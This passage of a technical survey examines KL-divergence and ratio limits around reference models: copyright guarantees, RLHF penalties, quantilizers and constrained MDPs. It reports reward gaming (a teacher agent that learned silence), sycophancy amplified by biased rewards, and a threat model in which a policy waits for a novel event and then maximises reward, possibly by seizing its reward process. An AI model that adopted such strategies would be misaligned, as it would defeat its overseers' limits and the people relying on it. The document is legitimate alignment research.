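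If the limit of 0.01 nats applied to each prompt separately, the rate could be at most 0.16% on any prompt. With a limit only on the average KL over prompts, the average rate still can't exceed 0.16%, because the average KL equals the KL divergence between the two joint distributions of prompts and responses, and the two-outcome formula applies to those too. An average limit therefore controls the overall rate as well as a per-prompt limit does, but it can allow a higher rate for users who send the worst prompts.

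The second effect of scale comes from the length of responses. Because token probabilities multiply, the log-ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. Taking the average over the policy's own responses gives the chain rule:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π} Σ_t KL(π(·|x, y_{<t})‖π_ref(·|x, y_{<t})),

where y_{<t} is the text before token t. A divergence of 0.01 nats at every token becomes 5 nats over 500 tokens, which would allow the password in 41% of responses. Per-token max divergences also add up. If each is 0.01 nats, the whole response can become at most e⁵, or 148, times as likely, and the password would appear in at most 0.015% of responses.

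*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that methods which correct individual tokens fail for this reason. Excluding an outlying token from the training loss doesn't bring the two policies closer together, so its method discards the whole response if any token exceeds the limit. *FlashREINFORCE* objects that this test becomes harder to pass as responses get longer, because it depends on the worst token, and uses an estimate of the average divergence per token instead. That makes the threshold comparable across lengths, but the total divergence it permits grows with length.

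A drawback of fixing the total KL is that the policy has to stay close to the reference model at nearly every token of a long response. Vijayavallabh derives from the chain rule that a policy with a total KL of at most K can differ from the reference by more than ε at no more than K/ε tokens on average. With a total of 1 nat, at most ten tokens per response, on average, can have a divergence above 0.1 nats, even if the response has 500 tokens.

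### Near access-freeness

In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) use divergence balls to define the behaviour of not copying protected works. To prove copying under United States law, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Similarity that arises by chance isn't infringement. Vyas and colleagues therefore compare a model with a "safe" model trained without access to the work.

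For each protected work C, let safe_C be such a model. A policy π is k-near access-free if

Δ(π(·|x)‖safe_C(·|x)) ≤ k for every prompt x and every work C,

where Δ is either max divergence or KL, measured in bits (1 bit is 0.69 nats). There is one ball for each work, with its own reference model, and the region is the overlap of all of them. This is an every-prompt constraint, and it depends only on outputs. Vyas and colleagues observe that a network whose weights encoded its whole training set might still satisfy it, provided that its responses never resembled the protected works.

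The bound on copying follows directly from the definition of max divergence. If Δ is at most k bits, then π(y|x) ≤ 2^k safe_C(y|x) for every response y. Let E be the set of responses substantially similar to C. Adding up the inequality over E gives

π(E|x) ≤ 2^k safe_C(E|x).

With k = 10, the model is at most 1,024 times as likely to copy the work as a safe model that never saw it. This is a strong guarantee for a long passage, because if the safe model would reproduce the passage by accident with probability 2^(−100), the model would reproduce it with probability at most 2^(−90).

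With KL the guarantee needs a further assumption, because KL limits only the average log-ratio. Vyas and colleagues assume that the log-ratio of the policy's responses is within a factor of 1 ± ε of its average, except with probability δ. The bound is then 2^((1+ε)k) safe_C(E|x) + δ. The assumption matters for the extreme policy in the password example, whose log-ratio averages 1 nat but is 11.5 nats for the 9.5% of responses that print the password and −0.1 nats for the rest. Unless ε is above 10, δ must be at least 9.5%, so the bound permits the rate in the table.

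The safe model will copy a work if the prompt contains the text and a request to repeat it. The policy may then copy it too without leaving the ball. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, because a word processor also reproduces whatever someone pastes into it.

They also show how to build such a model. They split the training data so that each protected work is in only one half, and train models q₁ and q₂ on the two halves. The new model gives each response the smaller of its probabilities under q₁ and q₂, rescaled so that the total is 1. The smaller probabilities add up to 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between q₁ and q₂ on the prompt, so rescaling multiplies them by 1/(1 − TV). No response is therefore more than 1/(1 − TV) times as likely under the new model as under either q₁ or q₂, and the max divergence is at most −log₂(1 − TV) bits. The radius thus depends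 on how much q₁ and q₂ differ on the prompt. It is 1 bit if TV is 0.5 and 6.6 bits if TV is 0.99.

### How a near access-free model can still copy

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2026) proves that this definition does not rule out verbatim copying. One of his constructions, which exploits the varying radius, is a training algorithm that stores each work under a description of its ideas and returns the work when a prompt matches the description. In his example, the prompt "Advice in rhyme for proceeding in life", with a few more details, could return *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*. A user may legitimately write such a prompt, because copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea.

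Only one half of the data contains the book, so q₁ returns it with certainty and q₂ answers like an ordinary model. Suppose q₂ gives the exact text a tiny positive probability. The smaller of the two probabilities is then zero for every response except the book, so after rescaling the combined model returns the book every time. The divergence on this prompt is −log₂ q₂(book), the full surprisal of the book under q₂, and at that value the bound on copying allows the book a probability of 1. Strictly, the combined model is not near access-free for any fixed, useful k. The example is therefore an objection to the recommended algorithm, not to the ball with a fixed radius.

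Cohen's other construction uses many prompts and a fixed k, however small. The safe model returns random bits whatever the prompt, ignoring its training data, so it has had no access to any of that data. With k = 10, another model can answer the prompt "block 1" with the first ten bits of the training data, "block 2" with the next ten, and so on. The safe model would produce each answer with probability 2^(−10), so the max divergence is exactly 10 bits on each prompt, yet a user who asks for every block gets the whole dataset.

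A smaller k only slows this down. With k = 0.1, the model can give the right value of a bit with probability 2^(0.1)/2, or 53.6%, rather than 50%. A user who asks for the same bit 2,000 times and takes the majority answer will be right more than 99.9% of the time. Cohen proves that the number of prompts needed grows only polynomially with the length of the data and with 1/k.

The bound holds for each response separately, but over m prompts the divergence between complete transcripts can reach mk bits, and the bound becomes 2^(mk) times the safe model's probability. Once mk reaches the surprisal of the work, the bound excludes nothing. Including the user's earlier prompts in x wouldn't help if the limit still applied to one reply at a time. The limit would have to cover everything a user can obtain across all conversations combined.

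Cohen designed these training algorithms to leak, so the theorems don't show that ordinary training would produce such models. He also accepts that near access-freeness protects against a single prompt chosen independently of the training data and may be useful in many natural settings. But a definition meant to guarantee the absence of copying has to exclude models built to copy, and near access-freeness doesn't. His replacement compares everything a user produces using the real model to what the same user would have produced using a model trained without the work. If the user would rarely have copied the work using the model trained without it, the definition requires that copying also be rare with the real model. This definition applies to a training algorithm and depends on what users do, so it no longer describes a region in policy space.

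### What a deployed limit guarantees

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) applies near access-freeness to whole responses as they are generated. It combines a safe model trained only on permissively licensed text with a more capable "risky" model that may have memorised protected works. At each token, the method moves from the safe model towards the risky one as far as an allowance permits. *Anchored Decoding* used an allowance of 3 nats per token, which gives a KL limit of 600 nats for a 200-token response. Vijayavallabh finds that the median surprisal of a protected 50-token passage under the safe model is only 159.8 nats, so the limit doesn't exclude reproducing such a passage with certainty. The same was true of all 758 longer passages that Vijayavallabh tested.

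At 0.5 nats per token the limit is 100 nats, and the passage could still appear with probability up to 63%. A vacuous limit doesn't mean the model will copy, but in tests with nine pairs of safe and memorising models, copying began when the allowance per token was between 0.88 and 1.17 times the passage's surprisal per token. This is close to the theoretical threshold for a passage as long as the response.

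Drawing n complete responses from the safe model and returning one of them, chosen by any rule, gives a radius that doesn't grow with length. A response can be returned only if it was drawn, so its probability is at most n times its probability under the safe model, and the max divergence is at most log n. With n = 64, that is 4.2 nats for a response of any length, which limits the 50-token passage to a probability of about 10^(−67.6). But after 38 prompts, the limit on the whole transcript reaches the passage's surprisal, as Cohen's argument would suggest. The method also can't solve a task that the safe model can't, because every response comes from that model. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, it scored 19%, while anchored decoding scored 62% with an allowance so large that it returned the risky model's answers.

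### Close outputs, different internals

A small KL divergence also doesn't guarantee that two models represent their inputs in similar ways. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that convert an input x into a vector f(x), have a vector g(y) for each possible output y, and give y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Language models compute next-token probabilities this way. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the whole representation space, each model's vectors are an invertible linear transformation of the other's, so the models contain the same information in different coordinates.

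Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose probabilities are nearly equal but whose vectors are not nearly equivalent. In each model, the vector for an input is closest in direction to the vector for its most likely output. The second model has the same output vectors as the first but assigns them to different outputs, and its input vectors are moved to match. Both models then have the same most likely output for each input, but different second most likely outputs. As the output vectors are made longer, nearly all the probability goes to the most likely output. The models still differ in their second most likely outputs, but these have so little probability that the KL divergence tends to 0.

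In a simulation, increasing the length of the output vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats. A standard measure of linear similarity between the input representations, which equals 1 when they are equivalent, stayed at or below 0.001.

Nielsen and colleagues propose another distance, the log-likelihood variance distance, which uses a fixed output y₀ for comparison. For each model and each other output y, let ψ(y) be the standard deviation, over inputs, of log π(y|x) − log π(y₀|x). Dividing log π(y|x) by ψ(y) puts the two models' log-probabilities on a common scale. The main term is the standard deviation, over inputs, of the difference between the two models' scaled log-probabilities, taken at the output where it is largest. A similar term exchanges the roles of inputs and outputs, and two terms with a small weight compare the scales. Unlike KL, this distance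 does not weight outputs by their probability, so disagreement about an unlikely output counts as much as disagreement about a likely one. In the simulation, it stayed at 1.32 while the KL divergence went to zero.

They prove that if the new distance is at most ε, their measure of dissimilarity between representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for the two-dimensional models in their experiments but about 0.0001 for a model with 4,096 dimensions. It was already too loose to apply to two image classifiers trained from different random starting points. Those classifiers had similar losses and a linear similarity of only 0.55, but they were not close in KL, with a divergence of 1.1 nats.

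*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) shows that a small KL divergence between two models implies similar representations if every output has a probability of at least τ. The squared distance between the models' logits, the scores from which they compute probabilities, is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. This makes the guarantee very weak for language models, but it doesn't show that real models with a small KL divergence usually have different representations.

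Different internals don't affect membership of a region, but they matter to someone who uses the reference model's internals to build, for instance, a detector of false statements and hopes it will work on every model in the ball. The disagreement about unlikely outputs can also affect behaviour directly if the temperature changes. Suppose one model gives a token a probability of one in a million, another gives it one in a thousand, and both otherwise produce the same alternative token. At temperature 1, the KL divergence from the second model to the first is 0.006 nats. At temperature 2, the second model produces the token in 3.1% of cases and the first in 0.1%, and the divergence is 0.076 nats, nearly 13 times as large. A ball with a radius of 0.01 nats around the first model would therefore include the second at temperature 1 but exclude it at temperature 2.

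## Does staying close to a trusted model define good behaviour?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, and then train the language model to earn a high reward. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the one they started from. The objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

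where r is the reward and β is the penalty weight. If the developers trust the reference model, closeness to it might seem to define good behaviour without any list of faults, since whatever the reference model almost never does, the trained model should rarely do either.

### How the penalty weight sets the radius

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) writes the same problem as maximising the expected reward inside a divergence ball, where the average KL divergence is at most a radius Δ. For each radius, some penalty weight gives the same best policy, but that weight depends on the reward model.

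If a reward model wrongly gives a bonus of 3β for agreeing with insistent users, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of agreeing with them by e³. For the earlier reference model at (0.03, 0.01), this raises agreement from 3% to 38%, the example model's rate, at a divergence of 0.7 nats. Halving β without changing the reward raises agreement to 93% and the divergence to 3.0 nats. On neutral prompts, a bonus of 0.7 times the original β would raise agreement only from 1% to 2%, at a divergence of 0.004 nats. The divergence depends on the reward as well as β, so a developer who reports only β has not specified a region.

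The radius limits how much reward the policy can gain. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that the best policy's gain is exactly β times the sum of its KL divergences from and to the reference model, or 1.06β in the insistent case above. The reward model measures that gain, so here all of it is extra agreement with falsehoods. They also show that an imperfect reward does more damage when its errors are larger and when β is smaller. In their experiments, PPO and a related method, GRPO, earned much less reward than the best policy at the same divergence, so a trained model may earn much less than its ball allows.

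### A prior or a stopgap?

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence about which responses are good. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward is then the posterior. Without the penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the response with the highest reward. They call this distribution collapse and argue that it would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect, because a language model should produce a range of responses.

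They recommend that developers first write down the distribution they want and then work out how to approximate it. If a chatbot must never swear, for example, the target gives zero probability to responses that contain swearing and keeps the relative probabilities of all the others. This distinguishes choosing the wrong target from failing to reach the right one.

Other alignment researchers, discussing this argument online, have called the penalty a stopgap. They argue that a reward model is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on, and that the penalty keeps the policy close to those responses. On their view, a developer who wants variety should reward it, and a perfect reward would make the penalty unnecessary. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also starts from the reward model's unreliability on unfamiliar responses, but changes the reward instead of limiting the distance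 from the reference model. Its method lowers the estimated reward of responses that are atypical of the reference model when choosing the best of several samples. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the reference model as a hedge, because optimizing a policy more strongly for an imperfect reward can raise the true reward at first and then lower it.

Much of this disagreement is about whether anyone will ever have a good enough reward. If developers can't reliably reward telling the truth, they have reason to keep the penalty permanently, even if it is only a stopgap. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers little help in choosing settings such as β. Under either view, the result depends on how good the reference model is.

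### The reference model's faults

Every ball contains its centre, so a limit on divergence from a reference model always permits the reference model's own faults. If the reference is the example model, at (0.38, 0.02), then a policy that agrees with insistent users 38% of the time has a divergence of zero. When the two classes of prompt are equally common, the nearest policy in the 5% region is 0.11 nats away, so a ball with a radius of 0.1 contains no policy from that region. Tightening the limit makes this worse, because it keeps the policy closer to the 38% rate.

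Training can also amplify the fault. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that when the reward slightly favours agreement, the increase in agreement is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the reference model's rate. A bonus of 0.1β for agreement raises a rate of 3% by 0.3 percentage points, but a rate of 38% by 2.4. A reference model that almost never agrees with falsehoods is therefore well protected against a small bias in the reward, but much less protected against a large one, as the rise from 3% to 38% showed.

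Their experiments found that rewards favouring agreement were common and changed models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose an extra penalty on agreement, just large enough to keep the trained model from agreeing with false beliefs more often than the reference model does. This prevents training from increasing the rate, but it treats the reference model's rate as acceptable, so starting from the example model, it would allow a rate of 38%.

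### A model that predicts a trusted agent

A better reference would be a person, or a group of people, whom the developers trust. Nobody can compute a person's response probabilities, so developers use a model that has learned to predict what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that this substitution can undo the protection. (This is Michael Cohen, not the Cohen of the copyright proofs.)

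They start from the fact that KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two policies can each be close to a third in the usual sense without being close to each other. Let τ be the trusted agent and ξ the model that predicts it. Suppose the agent never takes some terrible action, but the model gives that action a probability of 0.5%. Then KL(τ‖ξ) is only 0.005 nats, which is an excellent score for a predictor. If a policy π is identical to ξ, KL(π‖ξ) is 0, but KL(π‖τ) is infinite because π sometimes takes the terrible action and τ never does.

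Learning from examples makes only KL(τ‖ξ) small, because the examples come from the trusted agent. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) similarly notes that a developer who has an expert's demonstrations but not its probabilities can estimate the divergence from the expert to the policy but not the reverse. In the password example, limiting KL(τ‖ξ) still let a one-in-a-million response rise to 63%.

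This shows that a bad policy could be in the ball. Cohen and colleagues then argue that an ideal predictor would put one there. Such a predictor considers every computer program that could be generating the agent's actions. It gives each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and raises the weights of those that predict well. The argument then has four steps:

1. Choose an event E that has never happened. For each program h, there is another program h′ that copies h until E happens and from then on pursues the highest possible reward.
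2. Since E has never happened, h and h′ have made identical predictions, and no amount of past data can have changed their relative weights. If h′ is Δ bits longer, it still has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of h.
3. The predictor therefore gives at least a 2^(−Δ) share of its weight to the possibility that the trusted agent will pursue maximum reward after E.
4. A policy that waits for E and then does exactly that has a KL divergence of at most Δ bits from the predictor over its whole lifetime, however long that is.

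The extra length Δ covers descriptions of the event and the reward, a number that sets how close to the maximum the policy must get, and a small constant. "Add up the rewards" is a short program, and many events are easy to describe. If Δ is 100 bits, the total divergence is 69 nats, or less than 0.001 nats per token over 100,000 tokens. As in Wolf and colleagues' theorem about prompts, the bad component can have an extremely small weight because the divergence depends only on the logarithm of that weight.

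More training data barely helps. Some simple events stop being new as the data grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

A KL ball around the trusted agent wouldn't have this problem, since the divergence would be infinite for any policy that might do something the agent never does. A total variation limit would fail even when measured from the trusted agent. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, a reward-maximising policy raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the reward.

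The conclusion that the ball contains dangerous policies also assumes that pursuing near-maximal reward is dangerous, a premise Cohen and colleagues take from earlier work. A reward usually leaves out some things people care about, and a capable enough agent might secure its reward by taking control of the process that provides it. The ideal predictor is also uncomputable, and the theorem shows that a bad policy exists in the ball, not that training would find it.

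### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without instruction training, wrote the student's replies and also served as the reference model for the teacher. Another model scored the sentiment of each reply from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

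Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed an ordinary penalty, but a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. The researchers therefore built a limit into the network, so that the KL divergence over a whole conversation couldn't exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once the transcript contained several silences, Mixtral itself expected more. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats it moved towards the same pattern but couldn't keep it up throughout. GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the one with less training:

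| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model against 20-nat agent | Reference, 88.7% | Reference, 96.0% |
| Reference model against 10-nat agent | Reference, 84.7% | Reference, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

A model can always produce a response pattern that the reference model produces once in 22,026 conversations and still be only 10 nats from the reference model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the predictor but further than that from the people the predictor models. They didn't measure the agent's distance from those people, so this is a plausible guess.

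When conversations were longer but the total KL limit stayed the same, empty replies were about as common as in shorter conversations at 10 nats and more common at 20, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL, not the KL per token.

The experiment is good evidence that a policy can use a small amount of divergence to push a language model into a simple pattern and then stay there with little further divergence. It used one task and only seven training runs, one of which was discarded because the agent had learned too little. It also did not test whether reward-maximising policies are simple in general, since silence would be simple whatever the reward was.

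### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues instead propose a pessimistic predictor that asks for help. It keeps only the hypotheses about the trusted agent that have enough weight, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose two hypotheses remain about how a trusted person answers users who insist on an error. Under one, the person agrees 1% of the time and corrects the error 99% of the time. Under the other, the figures are 4% and 96%. The predictor agrees with probability 1%, corrects the error with probability 96%, and in the remaining 3% of cases asks a human what to do.

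If the true description of the agent is among the remaining hypotheses, the predictor never gives an action more probability than the agent does. A policy's divergence from the predictor is then at least as large as its divergence from the agent, so every policy in the ball around the predictor is also in the ball of the same radius around the agent. The true description stays in the set with high probability if the cutoff for discarding hypotheses is low enough. Vyas and colleagues' copyright method also took the smaller of two probabilities, but it had to rescale the results. Asking for help makes rescaling unnecessary.

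The drawback is that a predictor with many conflicting hypotheses might ask constantly. An earlier theorem shows that the probability of asking tends to zero over time. But nobody knows how to compute such a predictor efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. They suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but hesitate to recommend this where a failure could be catastrophic.

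Cohen and colleagues published *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* at a 2025 conference on uncertainty in AI. In an online thread with the same title, one commenter objected that the approach works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't do themselves. People can recognise and reward a cure for malaria even if they wouldn't have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues largely accept this, and aim for performance that is somewhat superhuman without being catastrophic. Another commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, the tiny changes to an image that fool a classifier, and suggested penalising conversations that look abnormal in summary as well as token by token. A summary like "the teacher never spoke" would look odd, but the commenter offered no test.

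### A ball around a model's default answer

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses a KL ball for a different purpose: to describe how far a company can shift the recommendations of an AI system that it buys. The centre is the system's default distribution over recommendations, p₀(·|x), when the prompt describes a decision x neutrally. The behavioural feasible set is

F(x) = {p(·|x) : KL(p(·|x)‖p₀(·|x)) ≤ κ(x)},

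where κ(x) is a "deviation budget" that depends mainly on the vendor's training. Prompts and instructions can move the system's recommendations within the set, but Park assumes that they can't enlarge it.

With two options, a company can reverse the system's recommendation only if the budget is large enough to lower the favoured option's probability to 50%. The minimum budget is ½ log(0.5/p₀) + ½ log(0.5/(1 − p₀)), where p₀ is now the default probability of the favoured option. For defaults of 90%, 99% and 99.9%, this gives 0.51, 1.61 and 2.76 nats. Once the default is strong, making the other option ten times rarer adds about 1.15 nats to the minimum.

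Park tested four models on 20 business decisions, each with a cautious option and one that served the company's immediate interests. In one scenario, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the model must choose between halting production and continuing while monitoring the contamination. Each model answered each scenario 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times under each of three pressures: shareholders' interests, a financial crisis and competition. Park counted a reversal when a model that favoured the cautious option by default chose it less than half the time under pressure.

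| Model | Scenarios with a cautious default | Average cautious share by default | Average under pressure | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 10 of 20 | 58% | 43% | 66.7% (20 of 30) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 19 of 20 | 92% | 82% | 8.8% (5 of 57) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 100% | 74% | 25.0% (15 of 60) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 98% | 1.7% (1 of 60) |

The averages cover only the scenarios with a cautious default. The two Llama models differ only in post-training, so the comparison is good evidence that post-training made cautious recommendations both more common and harder to reverse. It is weaker evidence that post-training made the model less responsive to pressure. The cautious share fell by 15 points in the base model and 10 in the instruct model, which isn't a large difference, but the base model started much closer to 50%. GPT-5 mini's cautious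 share moved by 26 points, yet its recommendations reversed less often than the base model's.

Each point in Park's set is a distribution that one model might give over recommendations for one decision under a particular framing. The set is therefore not a region in policy space, where each point is a whole policy. A neutral prompt and a prompt that mentions a crisis are two inputs to the same policy. One could turn the idea into a region by requiring that a policy's answers to every framing stay within κ of its own neutral answer. This paired-prompt constraint would admit a model that recommends the reckless option under every framing.

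The radius is also inferred, and Park describes it as latent. A reversal shows that the budget was at least as large as the threshold. A failure to reverse could mean that the budget is small, or that these three short framings were too weak to use it up. The budget isn't directly connected to the KL penalty in RLHF. That penalty limits the distance from the model before training, while Park measures distance from the default that training produced. Training had moved that default considerably. Instruct Llama favoured the cautious option in nine of the ten scenarios where base Llama didn't.

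How firmly a company would want the system to keep its default depends on what that default is. Neither commercial model reversed its default in any scenario about physical safety or honesty, which most users would welcome. In scenarios about the welfare of third parties, GPT-5 mini reversed under 78% of the pressures and Claude Haiku 4.5 under 11%, so a company's choice of vendor partly determines which trade-offs it can adjust.

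### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits the ratio of its action probabilities to those of a trusted distribution, instead of the KL divergence between the two distributions. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 as an alternative to agents that maximise utility, a numerical score for outcomes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an agent told only to make money on the stock market, which might cause a crash without regard for the damage. A q-quantilizer ranks the trusted distribution's actions by utility and picks at random from the top share q of the distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches 0 it picks the best action that the distribution can produce.

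No action is more than 1/q times as likely under the quantilizer Q as under the trusted distribution D. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

Σ_a Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ_a D(a) c(a),

so the expected cost is at most 1/q times what it would be under D. The guarantee holds even for costs that the designer never thought of, because c doesn't appear in the definition of the quantilizer. It is also the best policy with this guarantee. To protect against every possible cost, a policy has to keep every ratio at or below 1/q, and the highest utility under that limit comes from raising the best actions to the limit until the probability runs out.

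A 0.1-quantilizer is inside a max-divergence ball with a radius of log 10, or 2.3 nats. If 3% of the trusted distribution's responses agree with insistent users, at most 30% of the quantilizer's responses do, even if the utility function ranks agreement above everything else. A KL ball with the same radius allows up to 80%. For the one-in-a-million password, the limits are one in 100,000 for the quantilizer and 20% for the KL ball.

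The factor of 1/q multiplies the trusted distribution's faults, so a quantilizer based on the example model could agree with every insistent user. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studied quantilizers without a trusted model, in environments where some states display a false reward. Unlike a reward maximiser, an agent that chooses at random among high-reward states is guaranteed to avoid the worst possible loss, but the guarantee is weak when only a few states offer a high reward.

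A commenter in Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Single responses don't require training, because a developer can draw 100 responses from the reference model, rank them, and return one of the ten best at random. This makes no response more than ten times as likely as it was under the reference model.

A ratio limit would also protect better than a KL limit against the policy that waits for an unprecedented event. If that policy has a share of 2^(−100) in the predictor, a KL limit of 10 nats over the agent's lifetime still allows the agent to follow it with a probability of about 15%, while a max-divergence limit of 10 nats allows a probability of only about 2 in 10^26. But the developer has to apply the ratio limit to the whole lifetime at once. If the agent instead chooses afresh from the top tenth at every step, it can multiply the policy's probability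 by ten each time, and after 31 steps the limit no longer rules the policy out.

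## How does the region relate to constraint sets in safe reinforcement learning?

Safe reinforcement learning studies agents that pursue a reward within limits, such as a robot arm that must assemble a product without hitting anyone nearby. It also centres on a set of policies, the feasible set, which contains every policy that keeps certain expected costs below stated limits. For single prompts, a limit on expected cost defines the kind of region described so far. In conversations, a mixture of two permitted policies can break the limit, so the set needs a different description.

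### Costs, limits and the feasible set

In a Markov decision process, an agent in some state chooses an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process, the subject of Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), adds costs and limits. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the expected cost of a policy π as

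J_C(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t C(s_t, a_t)],

where s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, and the discount factor γ makes later steps count for less. (Their costs may also depend on the next state.) With costs C₁, …, C_m and limits d₁, …, d_m, the feasible set is

Π_C = {π : J_{C_i}(π) ≤ d_i for every i}.

The agent's task is to find the policy in Π_C with the highest expected reward.

A single-turn exchange is the simplest case. The state is the prompt, the action is the whole response, and the process then ends. If the cost is the scorer s(x, y), which is 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise, then

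J_C(π) = Σ_x μ(x) Σ_y π(y|x) s(x, y).

This is the average agreement rate m_μ(π), so a limit of 0.05 gives the 5% region. The inequality is linear in the response probabilities, so it restricts policies to a half-space, one side of a flat boundary in policy space. When the two classes of prompt are equally common, the allowed policies form the triangle in the corner of the unit square.

Several other regions are feasible sets too. An every-prompt constraint sets one expected-cost limit per prompt. The paired-prompt band |p − q| ≤ 0.05 combines two limits, one of which gives a negative cost to agreeing with a neutral user. The region defined by a chance constraint generally isn't a feasible set, because it needn't be convex. A KL ball is convex, but its boundary is curved, so no finite number of expected-cost limits reproduces it.

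*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this single-turn form to train language models. It requires the model's average safety score to exceed the reference model's by at least a chosen margin, which is equivalent to setting a fixed threshold. For example, if the reference is the example model, which agrees in 20% of responses on average, and the trained model must agree 15 percentage points less often, then it must agree in at most 5% of responses.

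The margin is more useful when the safety scores come from people's comparisons of two responses to the same prompt. These comparisons show only the differences between scores, so the scores would fit them equally well if 3 were added to the score of every response to one prompt. This would raise every policy's average by the same amount, so the margin between two policies would stay the same, but it can move a policy across a fixed threshold. A developer who has only comparisons therefore needs a reference model to define even a threshold region.

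### Where episodes start

The feasible set depends on the distribution of starting states, just as a behaviour region depends on the input distribution. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives an example with two states, left and right. An agent on the left can stay, for a score of 0, or move right, for a score of −1. An agent on the right has to stay there and scores 1. The constraint is that the expected score at the first step is at least 0. If half of all episodes start on the left, every policy is feasible. If 80% do, an agent on the left must stay there with probability at least 75%, and if all do, it must never move.

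The example also shows that the best feasible policy may have to randomise, and the same is true of the 5% region. Suppose the reward is 1 each time the model agrees with an insistent user, perhaps because those users then give higher ratings. If the two classes of prompt are equally common, the best policy in the region is (0.10, 0), which agrees with insistent users 10% of the time and never with neutral ones. The only deterministic policy in the region never agrees, so it gets zero reward.

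### The two-turn example

In a conversation, harm may depend on a combination of replies. Suppose a user asks twice whether a false statement about a drug dose is true, and acts on it only if the model agrees both times. Policy A agrees the first time and always corrects the error the second time. Policy B does the reverse, so neither policy ever causes harm.

The two policies can be mixed equally in two ways. If a coin toss before each reply determines which policy answers, the model agrees with probability ½ each time, so harm occurs in 25% of conversations. If a single toss at the start determines which policy handles the whole conversation, harm never occurs. A provider that splits its traffic between two versions of a model would therefore get different results depending on whether it assigns versions by message or by conversation.

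Let a be the probability that a policy agrees the first time, and b the probability that it agrees again after agreeing the first time. The probability of harm is ab, which isn't linear in the policy. The region ab ≤ 0.05 isn't convex, because it contains A and B, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), but not their midpoint (0.5, 0.5), where ab = 0.25.

An occupancy measure restores linearity by recording how often each state and action occur together. Szepesvári defines it as

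ν_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a),

where the factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. For short conversations, we can count every turn equally and leave out that factor, so that each entry is the expected number of times something happens per conversation:

| Situation and reply | Policy A | Policy B | Toss before each reply | One toss at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question: agrees | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
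| First question: corrects | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second question, after agreeing: agrees | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Second question, after agreeing: corrects | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Second question, after correcting: agrees | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Second question, after correcting: corrects | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

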